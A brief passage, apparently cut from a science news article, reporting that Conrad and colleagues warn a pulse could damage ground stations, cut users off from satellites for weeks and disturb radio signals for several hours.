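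Users on Earth might not be able to reach the satellites during those weeks. Conrad and colleagues warn that a pulse could damage ground stations and that the disturbed atmosphere could interfere with radio signals for several hours.
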